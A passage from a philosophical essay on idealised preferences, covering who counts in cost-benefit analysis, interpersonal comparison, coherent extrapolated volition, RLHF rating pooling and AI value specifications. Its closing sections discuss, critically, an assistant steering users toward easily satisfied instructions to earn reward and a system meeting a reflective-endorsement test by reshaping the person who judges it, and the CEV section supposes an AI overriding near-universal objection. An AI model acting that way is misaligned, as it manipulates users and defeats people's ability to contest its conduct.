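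Even then, a person can respond to pressure and still judge well. A farmer might fence his stream because he fears an inspector, watch the water clear over the next few summers, and decide that he should have done it long ago. The claim that he now judges better needs support beyond the history of his opinion, such as measurements of the water or a reason for caring about people and fish downstream. Those reasons would be just as good if he had come to the same opinion only because everyone at the feed store held it.

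## Which people and animals count once preferences are idealised

An idealisation procedure can settle which of a being's preferences count, but it doesn't determine which beings to apply it to. A farmer who fences his stream to protect the fish downstream takes them into account only because he happens to care about them. An official who adds up the preferences of everyone affected has to decide whether the fish count even if no farmer cares about them. Norton's account of considered preferences doesn't resolve this, and neither do Brandt's or Railton's.

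### Draining a wetland

Suppose a village is deciding whether to drain a wetland. An official scores each villager's felt preference, with positive numbers for draining and negative numbers for keeping, and assumes for the moment that a point means the same for everyone. Ana wants to graze cattle there (+60), Ben wants a shorter road to work (+30), and Cleo likes to watch the herons (−50). The total is +40, so the village should drain the wetland.

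Then the adults think it over. Ana learns that the wetland holds back floodwater that would otherwise cover her lower field, and her score falls to +10. Ben and Cleo find no reason to change theirs. The total is now −10, so the village should keep the wetland. But nobody has asked Dan, who is four and wants the playground his uncle says will be built there. He has only a felt preference, scored at +20, and no considered one. If the official adds his score, the total becomes +10, and the village should drain the wetland.

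| Who counts | Adults' felt preferences | Adults' considered preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben and Cleo | +40, drain | −10, keep |
| Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan | +60, drain | +10, drain |

The village keeps the wetland only if the official relies on the adults' considered preferences and also leaves Dan out. So even if she relies on considered preferences, she still has to decide whether to count Dan.

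Real decisions can depend just as heavily on whose interests are counted. Legal Planet's *Whose Interests Count?* (2022) reports that the Trump administration's estimate of the harm from climate change was about a tenth of the Obama administration's, mainly because it counted only effects inside the United States. Two officials who agreed on how badly a flood harms a family in Bangladesh could still produce estimates that far apart if only one of them counted harm abroad.

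### Why the circle can't close itself

Economists discuss membership as *standing*, a term they borrow from the legal rule about who may bring a case to court. Zerbe (2018), in *The concept of standing in benefit-cost analysis*, separates the question of whose preferences count (foreigners', for example) from the question of which preferences count (a thief's wish to keep what he stole, for example). An analysis can leave the first question unanswered. *The Social Discount Rate* defines citizens as "anyone whose valuations are counted" without specifying who those people are.

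Asking what people would want on reflection can't by itself settle who counts, because someone must first decide whom to ask. Suppose the official asks whether Ana, Ben and Cleo, with full information and plenty of time, would want Dan to count. She would have to explain why she asked those three, who might decide that only the village's landowners should count. If she instead asked everyone in the village and in the town downstream, which would flood if the village drained the wetland, nearly all of them might decide that everyone affected should count. Each group would approve of its own membership, much as each version of Ruth approved of how she had spent her year. To choose between the groups, the official needs a reason that doesn't come from either group's preferences. Political theorists call a similar difficulty in democracy the boundary problem. People can't vote on who may vote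 until someone has decided who takes part in that vote.

A defender could suggest starting with a small group, adding whomever its members would want to add on reflection, and repeating this until nobody wants to add anyone. If every starting point led to the same group, the circularity would do no harm. There is some reason to hope for this, since many people who think about why their own pain matters conclude that other people's pain matters too. But Victor, who wants to torture a stranger and has thought it through, wouldn't add the stranger, and a group that starts with Victor alone never grows. We could insist on starting with everyone who can suffer, but then we would have decided who counts before anyone had reflected.

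Trumbull (1990), in *Who has standing in cost-benefit analysis?*, takes the more promising approach of trying to settle particular cases from the basic value assumptions behind cost-benefit analysis. This avoids the circle because the premise about who counts comes from outside the preferences that the analyst adds up. A statute can also supply such a premise. The US National Environmental Policy Act, which Minteer quotes in *Introduction to Nature in Common*, refers to "present and future generations of Americans". An American official can use that phrase to decide whose preferences to count, but it gives a Canadian living downstream no reason to accept the limit. Norton's restriction to human beings is another such premise, as is the word "humanity" in coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought longer.

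### Beings that want things but don't deliberate

Dan is an easy case in one respect, because he will grow up. Some beings will never have a considered preference in Norton's sense. A division by Michael St. Jules, who writes about animal minds, helps to describe them. *Hedonic states* are feelings of pleasure or unpleasantness. *Felt desires* are urges such as hunger, craving or fear, which pull a being's attention towards something or away from it. *Belief-like preferences* are judgements that one thing is better or worse than another. *Choice-based preferences* are what a being chooses, or would choose, when it controls its own actions.

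Norton's considered preferences are a demanding kind of belief-like preference. His felt preferences include more than St. Jules's felt desires, since a man can want a cabin for thirty years but feel no urge for one on most days.

A newborn baby has hedonic states and felt desires but probably not much else. Dan can also judge that a playground would be better than a marsh. A woman with a severe cognitive disability may enjoy warm water, want her sister to stay, and choose the same blue cup every morning, without being able to check any of this against a view of the world. People with locked-in syndrome are in almost the opposite position, because they can hardly move and so can act on very few choices. St. Jules thinks this does not affect how much things can matter to them.

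It is harder to know what kinds of preferences animals have. Rats and pigs seem able to learn to signal anxiety, for instance by pressing a lever, whatever made them anxious. This suggests that they can recognise something bad about their own condition. St. Jules guesses that there is a 40 to 90 per cent chance that mammals in general have belief-like preferences, though he calls such figures fairly arbitrary. Even if pigs have belief-like preferences, they have no scientific theories or moral ideals, so they have no considered preferences.

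Philosophers have also imagined a version of *Star Trek*'s Vulcans who have no feelings at all but still judge some things better than others and plan accordingly. If only considered preferences count, a Vulcan who has thought everything through counts fully, and a screaming baby doesn't count. People may reasonably disagree about the Vulcan, but it is very hard to believe that the baby doesn't count.

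*Why only conscious preferences matter*, an essay on an online forum, proposes a test that would count the baby. A preference matters only if its holder can become consciously aware of it, and it is stronger the more it tends to grab the holder's attention. Dan's wish for a playground passes this test, and a heron's fear of a fox probably does too. A plant or a thermostat may have goals, but these have no strength, so they don't count. One commenter objected that plants do make trade-offs, for example by tolerating drier soil where the light is good. Another found it odd that our preferences should matter because our minds are too limited to attend to everything at once. The essay's writer conceded that the idea was incomplete and perhaps wrong. Even if it is right, it rests on a theory of consciousness, and the official couldn't have reached it by working out what Ana would want on reflection.

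### Three rules for such beings

An official deciding about beings that may lack considered preferences could count only considered preferences, count felt preferences where a being has no others, or use other people's considered preferences on the being's behalf. Whittington and MacRae (1986) describe similar options in *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis*. An analyst can count the preferences of those who have meaningful ones, count the welfare of those who can't express any, or accept representatives not chosen by those they represent.

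Counting only considered preferences gives bad results even for human beings. Suppose a village wants to close a heated pool where a woman with a cognitive disability floats every afternoon, which is the best part of her day. Under this rule, the closure doesn't count as a loss to her, because she has no considered preference about it. Her sister's wish to keep the pool open counts, but only as the sister's preference, and it would disappear if the sister died.

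A defender might reply that we should ask what the woman would want if she could deliberate, since Ana's considered preferences are hypothetical too. But we can picture Ana with better information and still recognise her. A version of the woman with a rationally adopted world view would have a very different mind. That version might find floating in warm water dull, but this would be a strange reason to close the pool to the woman as she is.

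Counting felt preferences where a being has no others protects the woman's afternoons, but it treats Dan and Ana unequally. Ana's score fell from +60 to +10 because she checked her wish against the facts, while the official counts Dan's +20 unchecked. If nobody plans to build a playground, Dan is as mistaken about the wetland as Ana was. The official can correct this by asking how much Dan would want the village to drain the wetland if he knew he would get a fenced pasture. If the answer is zero, the total returns to −10 and the village keeps the wetland.

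The rule also needs a clearer condition. Taken literally, it covers everybody, since nobody has yet formed a considered preference that meets Norton's definition. It must be meant for beings that *can't* usefully reflect, but a ten-year-old can reflect usefully only to some extent. And if Dan's felt preference counts, the official needs a reason to ignore a heron's. If the herons' preferences add up to −15, including them lowers the total with Dan's original +20 from +10 to −5, so the village keeps the wetland. She may still leave the herons out, but not on the grounds that they don't deliberate, since Dan doesn't either.

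The third rule, letting other people speak for a being, can mean two different things. One is that the being counts only through people who care about it. Leitzel and Shaikh say in *The economic standing of animals* that cost-benefit analyses of farm policy now work roughly this way. The analyses leave out farm animals' own preferences for better living conditions, although they can include the animals' welfare through what humans value. In the village, the herons count only through Cleo. If she moves away, the adults' considered total rises from −10 to +40, even though the herons need the wetland as much as before. The poisoned ducks in Rolston's example were in the same position, since few hunters saw them die.

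It can also mean appointing a guardian to say what would be good for the being, whatever the guardian personally wants. Stone (2010) argues in *Should Trees Have Standing?* that natural objects such as trees should have legal rights and guardians, and he also discusses a guardian for future generations. Dan's mother might act as his guardian and judge that he would soon tire of a playground but could catch frogs for years. If she gives draining a score of −5 on his behalf, the total is −15. But she may be wrong about what is good for Dan. One would check by looking at how he feels and how he is developing, not at what she prefers. So for a being like Dan, even a guardian's considered judgement has to be checked against his feelings and needs. A tree has no feelings to check, so its guardian needs some other idea of what is good for it.

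For everyday comforts, such as the heated pool, the best policy seems to be counting felt preferences after correcting obvious mistakes of fact. This works badly for vaccinations, which Dan would refuse because he is afraid of the needle. Letting a guardian decide will usually work better there. Neither policy follows from a theory of considered preferences.

### People who don't exist yet

People born in the village fifty years from now should be able to deliberate as well as Ana can, but the village's decision will help determine what they want. Suppose a hundred children will grow up fishing in the wetland if the village keeps it, and a hundred will grow up playing football on the dry land if the village drains it. Even after careful reflection, either group would be equally glad of the decision that shaped it, so adding up their scores can't settle which group the official should bring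 about.

Whether the village drains its wetland will affect who meets whom and when they start families, and therefore which children are born. Crespi (2011), in *The Fatal Flaw of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, argues that every social policy changes who will be born, at first in a few families and eventually everywhere. Cost-benefit analysis ignores this, and he concludes that its recommendations have almost no bearing on the choices policymakers face. This seems too strong. If draining the wetland means that houses will flood every spring, that is a reason against it whoever ends up living in them. But Crespi's point does mean that we can't explain this reason by saying those future residents would have been better off if the village had kept the wetland, because they would never have been born.

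Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, shows that choices which change preferences are a problem even within a single life. In his example, Paul is a struggling artist. If he goes to business school, he will come to care about success in finance and become a successful banker. Voorhoeve assumes that Paul's preferences are already rational and well informed at every stage, so further reflection won't help.

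Voorhoeve measures how well each life would satisfy Paul on a scale from 0 to 1. By Paul's present standards, the worst possibility is being a struggling artist with a banker's tastes, which scores 0, and the best is being a successful artist who loves art, which scores 1. Paul's present life scores 0.8, meaning he would be indifferent between keeping it and taking a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the best possibility and a 20 per cent chance of the worst. By the same standards, life as a successful banker with a banker's tastes scores only 0.3, but once Paul is a banker, he will give that life a score of 1.

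If we judge each life by the preferences Paul would have while living it, business school improves his life from 0.8 to 1. This ignores how much he now cares about remaining someone who loves art. If we judge both lives by his present preferences, business school lowers his score to 0.3. But then, once he was a contented banker, it would also be good for him to become an artist again against his wishes. The compromise of weighting his preferences by how long he has held them also has odd results. Someone who loved art for thirty years and has loved banking for ten would benefit from evening classes in art appreciation, even if he thought them worthless.

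Voorhoeve suggests measuring welfare by a list of goods that people with different values can all recognise, such as health, leisure, family life and success in one's main projects. He would add whatever helps people keep or develop the values they want to have. An official could use such a list for the hundred future villagers without guessing what they will like. She could conclude from it that she should prevent floods, but not whether fishing is better than football.

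Future people can also be included in the analysis and still count for very little. In *Discounting . . . on Stilts*, Kysar complains that cost-benefit analysis is presented as a way to resolve questions that are already settled by its own framework. His main example is discounting, which reduces future costs and benefits by a fixed percentage for every year of delay. At 5 per cent a year, a million dollars of flood damage a century from now counts as about $7,600 today. An analyst who uses this rate includes the people who will suffer the flood, but has largely decided how much they matter before looking at the wetland.

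### Adding one person's score to another's

The wetland example assumed that a point means the same for everyone, but the villagers' preferences don't guarantee this. Ana's preferences determine how she ranks her options, and her choices between gambles can show the relative sizes of the gaps between them. But neither determines the size of a point. If the official multiplied all of Ana's scores by three, the new scores would represent the same preferences. Her considered score would rise from +10 to +30, and the adults' total would rise from −10 to +10.

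The official can at least look for evidence of Ana's felt preferences in her behaviour, such as whether she loses sleep over the decision. But the official can't observe how Ana would behave if she had finished reflecting.

*Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman 2016) examines a solution that goes back to Harsanyi. Besides preferences about their own circumstances, people can have *extended preferences*, which compare being one person in one situation with being another person in another. Someone might prefer being Ana, with Ana's tastes, in a village with a wetland to being Cleo, with Cleo's tastes, in a village without one. Greaves and Lederman think such preferences make sense. A sick person can prefer to be well even if she knows she won't recover, so Ana can prefer to be Cleo even though she knows she is Ana.

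If everybody had the same extended preferences, those preferences would give a single ranking of everyone's possible lives. Harsanyi thought that fully informed people would share the same extended preferences, because people's tastes have causes, and we can include those causes in the description of each life. Greaves and Lederman reply with an example from the philosopher John Broome. Olga would rather be an academic with an academic's tastes and upbringing than a banker with a banker's tastes and upbringing. Neil prefers the reverse, even though both have taken the causes of those tastes into account.

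Disagreement of this sort can make the official's ranking go in a circle. Suppose that Ana and Ben would each be better off, by their own lights, if the village drained the wetland. But everyone, including the two of them, would rather be Ana with the wetland than Ben without it, and would rather be Ben with the wetland than Ana without it. Each person's preferences can be perfectly consistent. The official wants to respect what people prefer for their own lives, and also any comparison on which everyone agrees. She must then rank these lives as follows:

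1. Ana without the wetland is better off than Ana with it.
2. Ana with the wetland is better off than Ben without it.
3. Ben without the wetland is better off than Ben with it.
4. Ben with the wetland is better off than Ana without it.

She is back where she started, like the stamp collector. She could avoid this if every idealised person accepted Ben's ranking of Ben's possible lives and Ana's ranking of Ana's. But Greaves and Lederman find no reason why informed people would. For example, Olga may think so little of bankers' tastes that, if she had to have them, she would rather be an academic and leave those tastes unsatisfied.

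One could define a rational person more strictly, and require idealised people to follow the facts about who is better off wherever such facts exist. But if they can still disagree about other things, every disagreement makes two lives impossible to compare. In a large country, a single person who regarded education as harmful, even after reflection, would prevent us from saying that a life with more education is better than an otherwise similar life with less.

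One could instead require idealised people to agree about everything, but then we couldn't work out each person's considered preferences separately. What Robert would want under ideal conditions might depend on whether Sarah exists, even if he cares nothing about her, because his idealised self has to agree with hers. Similarly, adding the people downstream to the group might change what Ana would want on reflection, so the official would have to decide who counts before she could say which of Ana's preferences count. The definition would also be circular, since a life would be better because rational people prefer it, and people would be rational partly because they prefer better lives.

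Greaves and Lederman mention two other approaches. One compares people by how high an outcome stands in their own rankings. If draining and keeping the wetland were the only two outcomes, each person would rank one a single step above the other, and the result would be a majority vote. Ana and Ben would outvote Cleo however strongly she felt. The other holds that some people simply want things more than others do, as one child may want ice cream more than another does. People normally talk this way, but the official would still need a way to measure how much each person wants something.

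St. Jules thinks attention may measure how strong felt desires are, but he doubts that any good measure exists for judgements of value. If he is right, the official could compare Dan's longing for a playground with a heron's hunger more easily than she could compare what Ana and Cleo would each prefer on reflection. That would be a problem for anyone who wants to add up considered preferences, because idealising them removes the evidence of how strong they are.

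### Caring about more than one's own welfare

Perhaps 20 of Cleo's 50 points for keeping the wetland reflect her enjoyment of the place, and the other 30 reflect her concern for the herons. The official may count only the 20 if she thinks her job is to promote people's well-being. The adults' considered total is then +20, so the village should drain the wetland.

Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, argues against discarding the rest of Cleo's preference. His example is a choice between saving 10,000 acres of rain forest and getting an important boost to your career. Someone can prefer to save the forest without thinking that this would be better for her. If getting whatever she prefers must be better for her, she can never knowingly sacrifice her own good. If only some of her preferences count toward her well-being, an official who promotes her well-being may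 ignore what she cares about most.

He compares such an official to a waiter. You order a salad, and the waiter asks what you would want if health didn't matter. You say ice cream, so he brings it and insists that he hasn't imposed his own view, because you said you wanted it.

Sobel proposes an *autonomy principle*. An informed person should decide which of her concerns receive the weight she is due, knowing how that weight will be combined with other people's. She doesn't get to decide how much weight she has. Cleo may therefore use all 50 of her points for the herons.

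This can make some beings count more than others. If the herons already count in their own right, Cleo's concern gives them extra weight, while the leeches in the same water get none because nobody cares about them. A popular villager would likewise count for more than a hermit because his friends care about him. Harsanyi avoids this result by excluding preferences about other people. Sobel could reply that the extra weight belongs to Cleo, and that nobody would object if she left her money to the herons. That reply is convincing when the villager and the hermit both have enough to live on, but much less so if the hermit goes without medicine because he has no friends.

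Amartya Sen raised a different problem, that an idealist's readiness to sacrifice his own well-being completely for a cause doesn't make it acceptable for others to ignore his well-being as long as the cause does well. Sobel calls this a powerful objection and suggests that a person's basic needs should perhaps always count, with the autonomy principle applying to everything else. If the idealist uses his weight to protect the rain forest, the official may ignore his taste for good coffee, but she may not let him starve. Sobel also separates the idealist from someone who asks for nothing because others have taught her that she matters less. Her preferences aren't yet fully her own, so the autonomy principle itself gives a reason to question them.

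Dan and the woman who floats in the pool can't tell the official how to use their weight, but they still have some protection if their basic needs always count. Dan's need for a dry house would then count whatever he said about the playground. The herons need to eat too, but Sobel starts from the claim that an adequate moral theory must take at least each *person* into account, which leaves open whether the herons' need counts.

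## Which preferences public agencies and AI systems should serve

Once an official has decided to count Cleo, Dan and perhaps the herons, she still has to decide what to find out about them. She could ask Cleo what she wants today, record how often Cleo visits the wetland, invite her to a weekend of discussion, or predict what she would want if she thought it through. Designers of AI systems have the same options, and they usually know much more about what their users do than what they think.

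Suppose Omar has told an AI assistant that he is trying to give up smoking, but at midnight he asks it where he can buy cigarettes. That is his *request*. His *choices* over the past month have been to buy a packet most nights. His *deliberated judgement*, reached after talking to his doctor, is that he wants to quit. Someone might also *predict* that, with full information and perfect self-control, he would want the assistant to tell him that every shop is shut.

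| What to serve | What one observes | What one infers | Who can contest the result | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present requests | What the person asks for | What they mean by it | The person, by asking again | The request is hasty or rests on a mistake |
| Choices | What the person buys, clicks or does | The preference behind the choice | The person, if they know how others interpret their behaviour | The choice comes from habit, addiction or a lack of options |
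| Deliberated judgements | What the person concludes after time and information | That deliberating improved their judgement | The person, and anyone who objects to the way the organisers ran the process | The organisers steer the result, or it soon fades |
| Predictions of what people would want | Past statements and behaviour | The preference itself | Hardly anyone, unless the person later reports a view that can test it | The forecaster substitutes her own values |

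If the assistant misunderstands Omar's request, he can correct it in seconds. He would find it much harder to correct a prediction that his ideal self would want the assistant to lie, because that ideal self does not exist and cannot deny it. But the actual Omar can object to the lie, and a designer's confidence in her prediction is not a good enough reason to ignore him.

### Adding up what people would pay

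Public agencies that use cost-benefit analysis rely on people's actual choices, or on surveys, such as contingent valuation, that ask about hypothetical ones. For each person, the analyst estimates the most they would pay for a change they want, or the smallest payment they would accept for a change they don't want. She then adds up the gains and losses and recommends the option with the highest net total.

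Suppose a port wants to expand into a marsh in a district of 10,000 households. Of these, 9,000 would each pay up to $20 to keep the marsh. The other 1,000 expect work from the port and would each pay up to $300 for the expansion. If nothing else is at stake, the expansion is worth $300,000 and the marsh $180,000. The analyst recommends the expansion, although nine households in ten would vote against it.

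Norton sees one advantage of willingness to pay as its ability to measure how strongly people want something, which a yes-or-no vote doesn't. The method can also include someone who thinks the marsh has value in its own right. An economist who disagrees with her can still ask what she would pay to protect the marsh apart from any use she might make of it, and enter her answer as the marsh's *existence value*. Some economists present the final total only as a hypothesis about what society values, which other people can test.

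But what people would pay also depends on what they have. If the 1,000 households are rich, $300 may matter less to each of them than $20 does to a pensioner on the other side of the marsh. The analyst could give more weight to poorer people's money, but she can't work out how much more from their choices. Residents can contest her data and arithmetic, which is a strength of the method, but they can't use it to argue that some of their neighbours' wants are bad, because it takes everyone's preferences as given.

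### Deciding which measure to use

Norton thinks cost-benefit analysis is useful but incomplete. People from different disciplines would like a common way to discuss environmental values, and he points out that they could share a procedure for deciding which measure suits which problem, without converting every result into a single unit. He calls this *two-tier* analysis. The first tier contains several criteria for a good decision, possibly including cost-benefit analysis, and the second contains rules for when each criterion applies.

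Norton's example comes from the economist Talbot Page, who applies an efficiency criterion to effects within a generation and a conservation criterion to effects over several generations. Under the efficiency criterion, the district might use willingness to pay to set a parking charge at the marsh, since it can change the charge next year if it turns out badly. If dredging would destroy the marsh for centuries, the conservation criterion would apply, and might require the port to leave enough of the marsh for it to recover. The agency could then use cost-benefit analysis to find the cheapest way of doing that.

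Norton compares a household budget with a constitutional convention to show why one criterion isn't enough. When a family saves for a holiday next summer, it gives up things it could buy this week, so it makes sense to express the holiday's value in terms of present spending. The delegates who drafted the US constitution also had budgets, and some were merchants who could expect to gain or lose from federal control of trade. But a delegate who voted only according to his own finances would have been a bad citizen, and it would have been odd to ask the delegates how much they were willing to pay for the rule of law.

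Norton thinks that a community drawing up a long-term plan for its landscape is more like the convention than the family. Its members are deciding what sort of place they want it to be, and he calls the values involved *aspirations*. Adding up individual gains and losses is also hard in practice in such cases, because nobody can list everything an ecosystem does for people, name those who would suffer if it changed, or say which of its features are essential. Someone considering whether to pay for a lower risk of cancer has a much clearer idea of what she would be buying.

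This approach takes account of people's considered views without requiring anyone to work out a complete world view. However, a lot depends on who classifies the problem. The port will describe the dredging as routine maintenance, while conservationists will call it irreversible. Norton admits that he isn't sure how many kinds of decision there are or how sharply they differ, since even a delegate at a convention may reasonably consider what he would lose under a new rule. The conservation criterion could also place heavy burdens on poor people now for the sake of future people who may be richer.

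Still, residents can take part in an argument about how to classify the dredging. Ecologists can study whether the marsh would recover, and anyone can have a view about what the district owes its residents' grandchildren. A single cost-benefit total reduces much of this disagreement to the choice of a discount rate, which few residents will ever hear about.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that an AI system much more intelligent than any human should act on people's idealised preferences. According to LessWrong's article of the same name, Yudkowsky argued that it wouldn't be enough to program in what we think we want. The AI should work out what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, were more like "the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together.

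Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives a later version, which one can set out in four steps.

1. Start with all the human beings who exist now.
2. Predict what each would want the AI to do if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast and consider all the arguments, understood themselves perfectly, and had better self-control.
3. Find out where most of these predicted wants agree.
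4. Act on them only to that extent.

For example, nearly everyone might still want the AI not to turn them into paperclips, but continue to disagree about many other things. The third step makes the proposal somewhat modest, because the AI wouldn't impose one person's ideals on everybody else. The designers also wouldn't have to write down their own values, which could contain mistakes they would later regret.

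LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems: nobody knows how to write such a program, and human values may not converge. It adds that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost immediately. He came to think he had confused the question of how an AI should first decide what to do with the question of what sort of world would be nice to live in. In a note added to his own text, he is less severe, saying the proposal isn't too far off.

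Even perfect programmers would have to choose a procedure for idealising people's preferences, as Ruth had to. If the AI showed everybody the arguments in a different order, they might agree about different things. The rule about agreement would help only if the AI also ignored any preference that depended on the order, and that might leave it with very few preferences to act on.

The result would also be almost impossible to contest. Suppose the AI announced that humanity, on reflection, would want to abolish music. Nearly everyone alive would object, but the AI could answer that they had not yet considered all the arguments. They couldn't tell a serious error in its prediction from wisdom they were too ignorant to appreciate. Arbital recommends the proposal only to designers who are extremely confident that they can give an AI a complicated goal, and the designers of Omar's assistant don't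 have that confidence.

Yudkowsky's proposal extrapolates only what humans want. Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (2023) objects that such an AI could also affect animals, and perhaps future digital minds, in ways that matter morally. It proposes *sentientist* coherent extrapolated volition, which would extrapolate the wants of all sentient beings.

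Under the original version, the AI would have no reason to protect pigs if better-informed people turned out not to care about them. A defender might reply that such people would care, but the pigs would still count only through humans, as the herons count only through Cleo. The defender might also say, correctly, that nobody can call the lack of protection a mistake without appealing to something beyond human values. But limiting the group to humans also needs a reason, and the humans' own extrapolated wants can't supply one without circular reasoning.

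Moret's version also has difficulties. Like the galaxy-brained Fido, a pig that could follow every argument the AI knew might be a poor guide to what is good for an actual pig. And if every digital mind counts, a company that made a billion copies of one mind could outvote humanity. Giving the copies less weight would require someone to decide how much less before the AI began extrapolating.

### Preferences as evidence of values

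Designers of present-day systems learn mostly from what people choose and how they rate things. A common model assumes that people tend to choose what they prefer but sometimes slip. The probability *P* that someone chooses an option *c* is then given by

*P*(*c*) ∝ exp(*β* × *U*(*c*)),

where *U*(*c*) is the expected utility of the option to that person and *β* measures how reliably they choose the better one. If *β* is zero, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose the best option.

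Suppose someone opens a video rather than an article 73 per cent of the time. This fits the model equally well if *β* is 1 and the video is worth one unit of utility more than the article, or if *β* is 2 and the difference is half a unit. Neither version shows whether the person enjoys videos, is too tired to read, or taps whatever the app puts at the top of the screen.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong goal for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to people's values. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, which a ranking of options doesn't record. For instance, two travellers may both prefer the train to the plane, one because it is cheaper and the other because it pollutes less. If the plane becomes the cheaper option, an assistant that knows only their rankings can't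 tell which traveller will switch. On this view, an assistant should use preferences as evidence to find out what people value.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs the standards against each other where she can, and then decides. Sometimes she can't weigh them. In their example, someone must choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. A system that gives every option a single score will rank these two even if she can't.

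Common methods of training AI systems already treat preferences partly as evidence of what is helpful. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of outputs from an AI system. A second model learns to predict their ratings, and the designers then train the system to produce outputs that this model scores highly. The raters usually judge something such as how well each output follows the instructions. Someone who dislikes poetry can still recognise which of two poems better fits a user's request. So the designers can learn about a standard of helpfulness from the ratings, but may learn little about what the raters want for themselves.

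Designers of AI systems usually pool many people's ratings, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a recent result that this amounts to using a voting rule called the *Borda count*. Under this rule, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. Suppose three raters rank three answers A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. Then A gets six points, B gets seven and C gets two. B wins, although most raters prefer A. A designer may have good reasons for using this rule, but she should know that she is using a voting rule when she pools ratings.

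Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an assistant can serve a person's informed preferences instead if her preferences change only because she learns or reasons. This doesn't help when her values change, for instance because she adopts a new way of life or adapts to an oppressive one, since her later preferences aren't necessarily better informed than her earlier ones. They also think it is far from clear how anyone could put coherent extrapolated volition into practice.

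They propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role. For a general assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant recognizes that it may be wrong about what a person wants. It helps her make hard choices without pretending to know the best answer, and lets her values change without manipulating her. It also respects other people, so it may refuse to help her harm them.

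This description is sensible, but it doesn't settle what the system should do about Omar. A good assistant respects his autonomy, which is a reason to give him directions, but it also recognises that his values can take priority over his immediate requests, which is a reason to remind him of his plan first or perhaps to refuse. People who agree that the system should be a good assistant could still disagree about which of these it should do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in such standards to negotiate them, but someone has to decide who takes part.

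### Writing values down

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) develop this argument further in *Full-Stack Alignment*. They argue that attempts to defend preferences as a basis for value, by correcting them for bias or giving people full information, always bring in outside standards. Deciding what counts as full information, or which choices to set aside as addictive, requires a view about what is good for people. Even asking people for their preferences requires one, because there are infinitely many comparisons one could ask about. To learn whether someone values integrity, for example, an interviewer has to know that questions about breaking promises under pressure are relevant.

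They extend the argument to institutions. A person wants meaningful contact with friends, but nobody measures that. Her social media app measures how long she scrolls, the company that runs it reports daily users, and the company's investors look at quarterly revenue.

Edelman and colleagues recommend *thick models of value*, which represent what people care about together with their reasons. For example, a user who asks about health might mean vitality and joy, and an assistant with such a model could check this before producing a plan for living as long as possible. Edelman and colleagues say the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. They also intend it to distinguish values from things like fads and addictions by what most people would recognise as a legitimate value. Holbrook's charge against Norton, that such a theory relies on social opinion, therefore arises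 again.

Many developers describe in ordinary language how their systems should behave. Edelman and colleagues classify OpenAI's Model Spec and Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, as "values-as-text". They object that such text leaves open what values are and how they fit together, so vague principles fail in new situations and developers have to keep patching them.

Some of these documents address Omar's problem fairly directly. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude not to serve people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests. Anthropic also says it matters whether people who rely on Claude for a task would endorse that reliance on reflection. But when someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Anthropic wants Claude generally to favour their autonomy. In the 2025 versions of its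 Model Spec, OpenAI says its assistant exists to help users, not to flatter them or always agree with them.

Anthropic's guidance gives Claude a reason to mention Omar's plan and a reason to give him directions if he still wants them. What Omar would endorse on reflection is therefore one consideration among several, and the guidance doesn't authorise Claude to act on whatever an ideal Omar would want. That seems right for a midnight request, partly because Omar can reply when Claude reminds him of his plan.

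Users can at least read such documents and criticise them, which they can't do with a model that has learned to predict ratings. But they can't easily check how far training produced the behaviour the documents describe. Being able to check this also matters to public agencies that buy AI systems. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to give people access to its archives because Anthropic claimed the models were aligned with human values, and that nobody had independently evaluated this claim.

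Smart and colleagues also studied how researchers use the word "value". They began with four influential papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and selected 94 that deal centrally with value alignment. Most of the 94 never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. Smart and colleagues chose and scored the papers themselves, largely from the most cited ones, so newer or less cited work could look different. They also worry that developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters. A human rater who thinks a question leaves out something important can complain. When a model does the rating, people may lose that way of contesting the values the system learns.

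### When the system has shaped the preferences

An AI system that talks to someone every day may change what that person wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that this could happen without anyone intending it, because an assistant that earns more reward for some tasks than for others has an incentive to steer its user towards instructions that are easier to satisfy.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, want designers to evaluate the whole course of events between a person and a system, including the changes in that person's preferences and beliefs. The system tries to improve the person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within several constraints. One of these is *reflective endorsement*. If *τ* is everything that happened and *θ* is the person's set of preferences at the end, the system must keep

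*D*(*τ*, *θ*) ≤ *ε*,

where *D* measures how dissatisfied the person would be on looking back and *ε* is the most dissatisfaction allowed. *D* is high if, by her final preferences, she would rather that some readily available alternative had happened.

Judging an assistant's help by the user's final preferences has an obvious attraction. Lena, for example, asks an assistant to help her learn the cello, and in the third week she hates its reminders to practise. A year later she can play and is grateful for them. If we judge the reminders by what she wanted in the third week, they were a mistake, but by her final preferences they weren't.

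Suppose her brother Max spends the same year with a betting app, which gradually turns him from someone who bets once a month into a keen gambler. By the end, he loves gambling and thinks the app has improved his life. The app also did well, judged by his final preferences. A system that can change *θ* can meet the condition by changing the person who will judge it, just as hypnosis would have produced a Ruth who approved of hypnosis.

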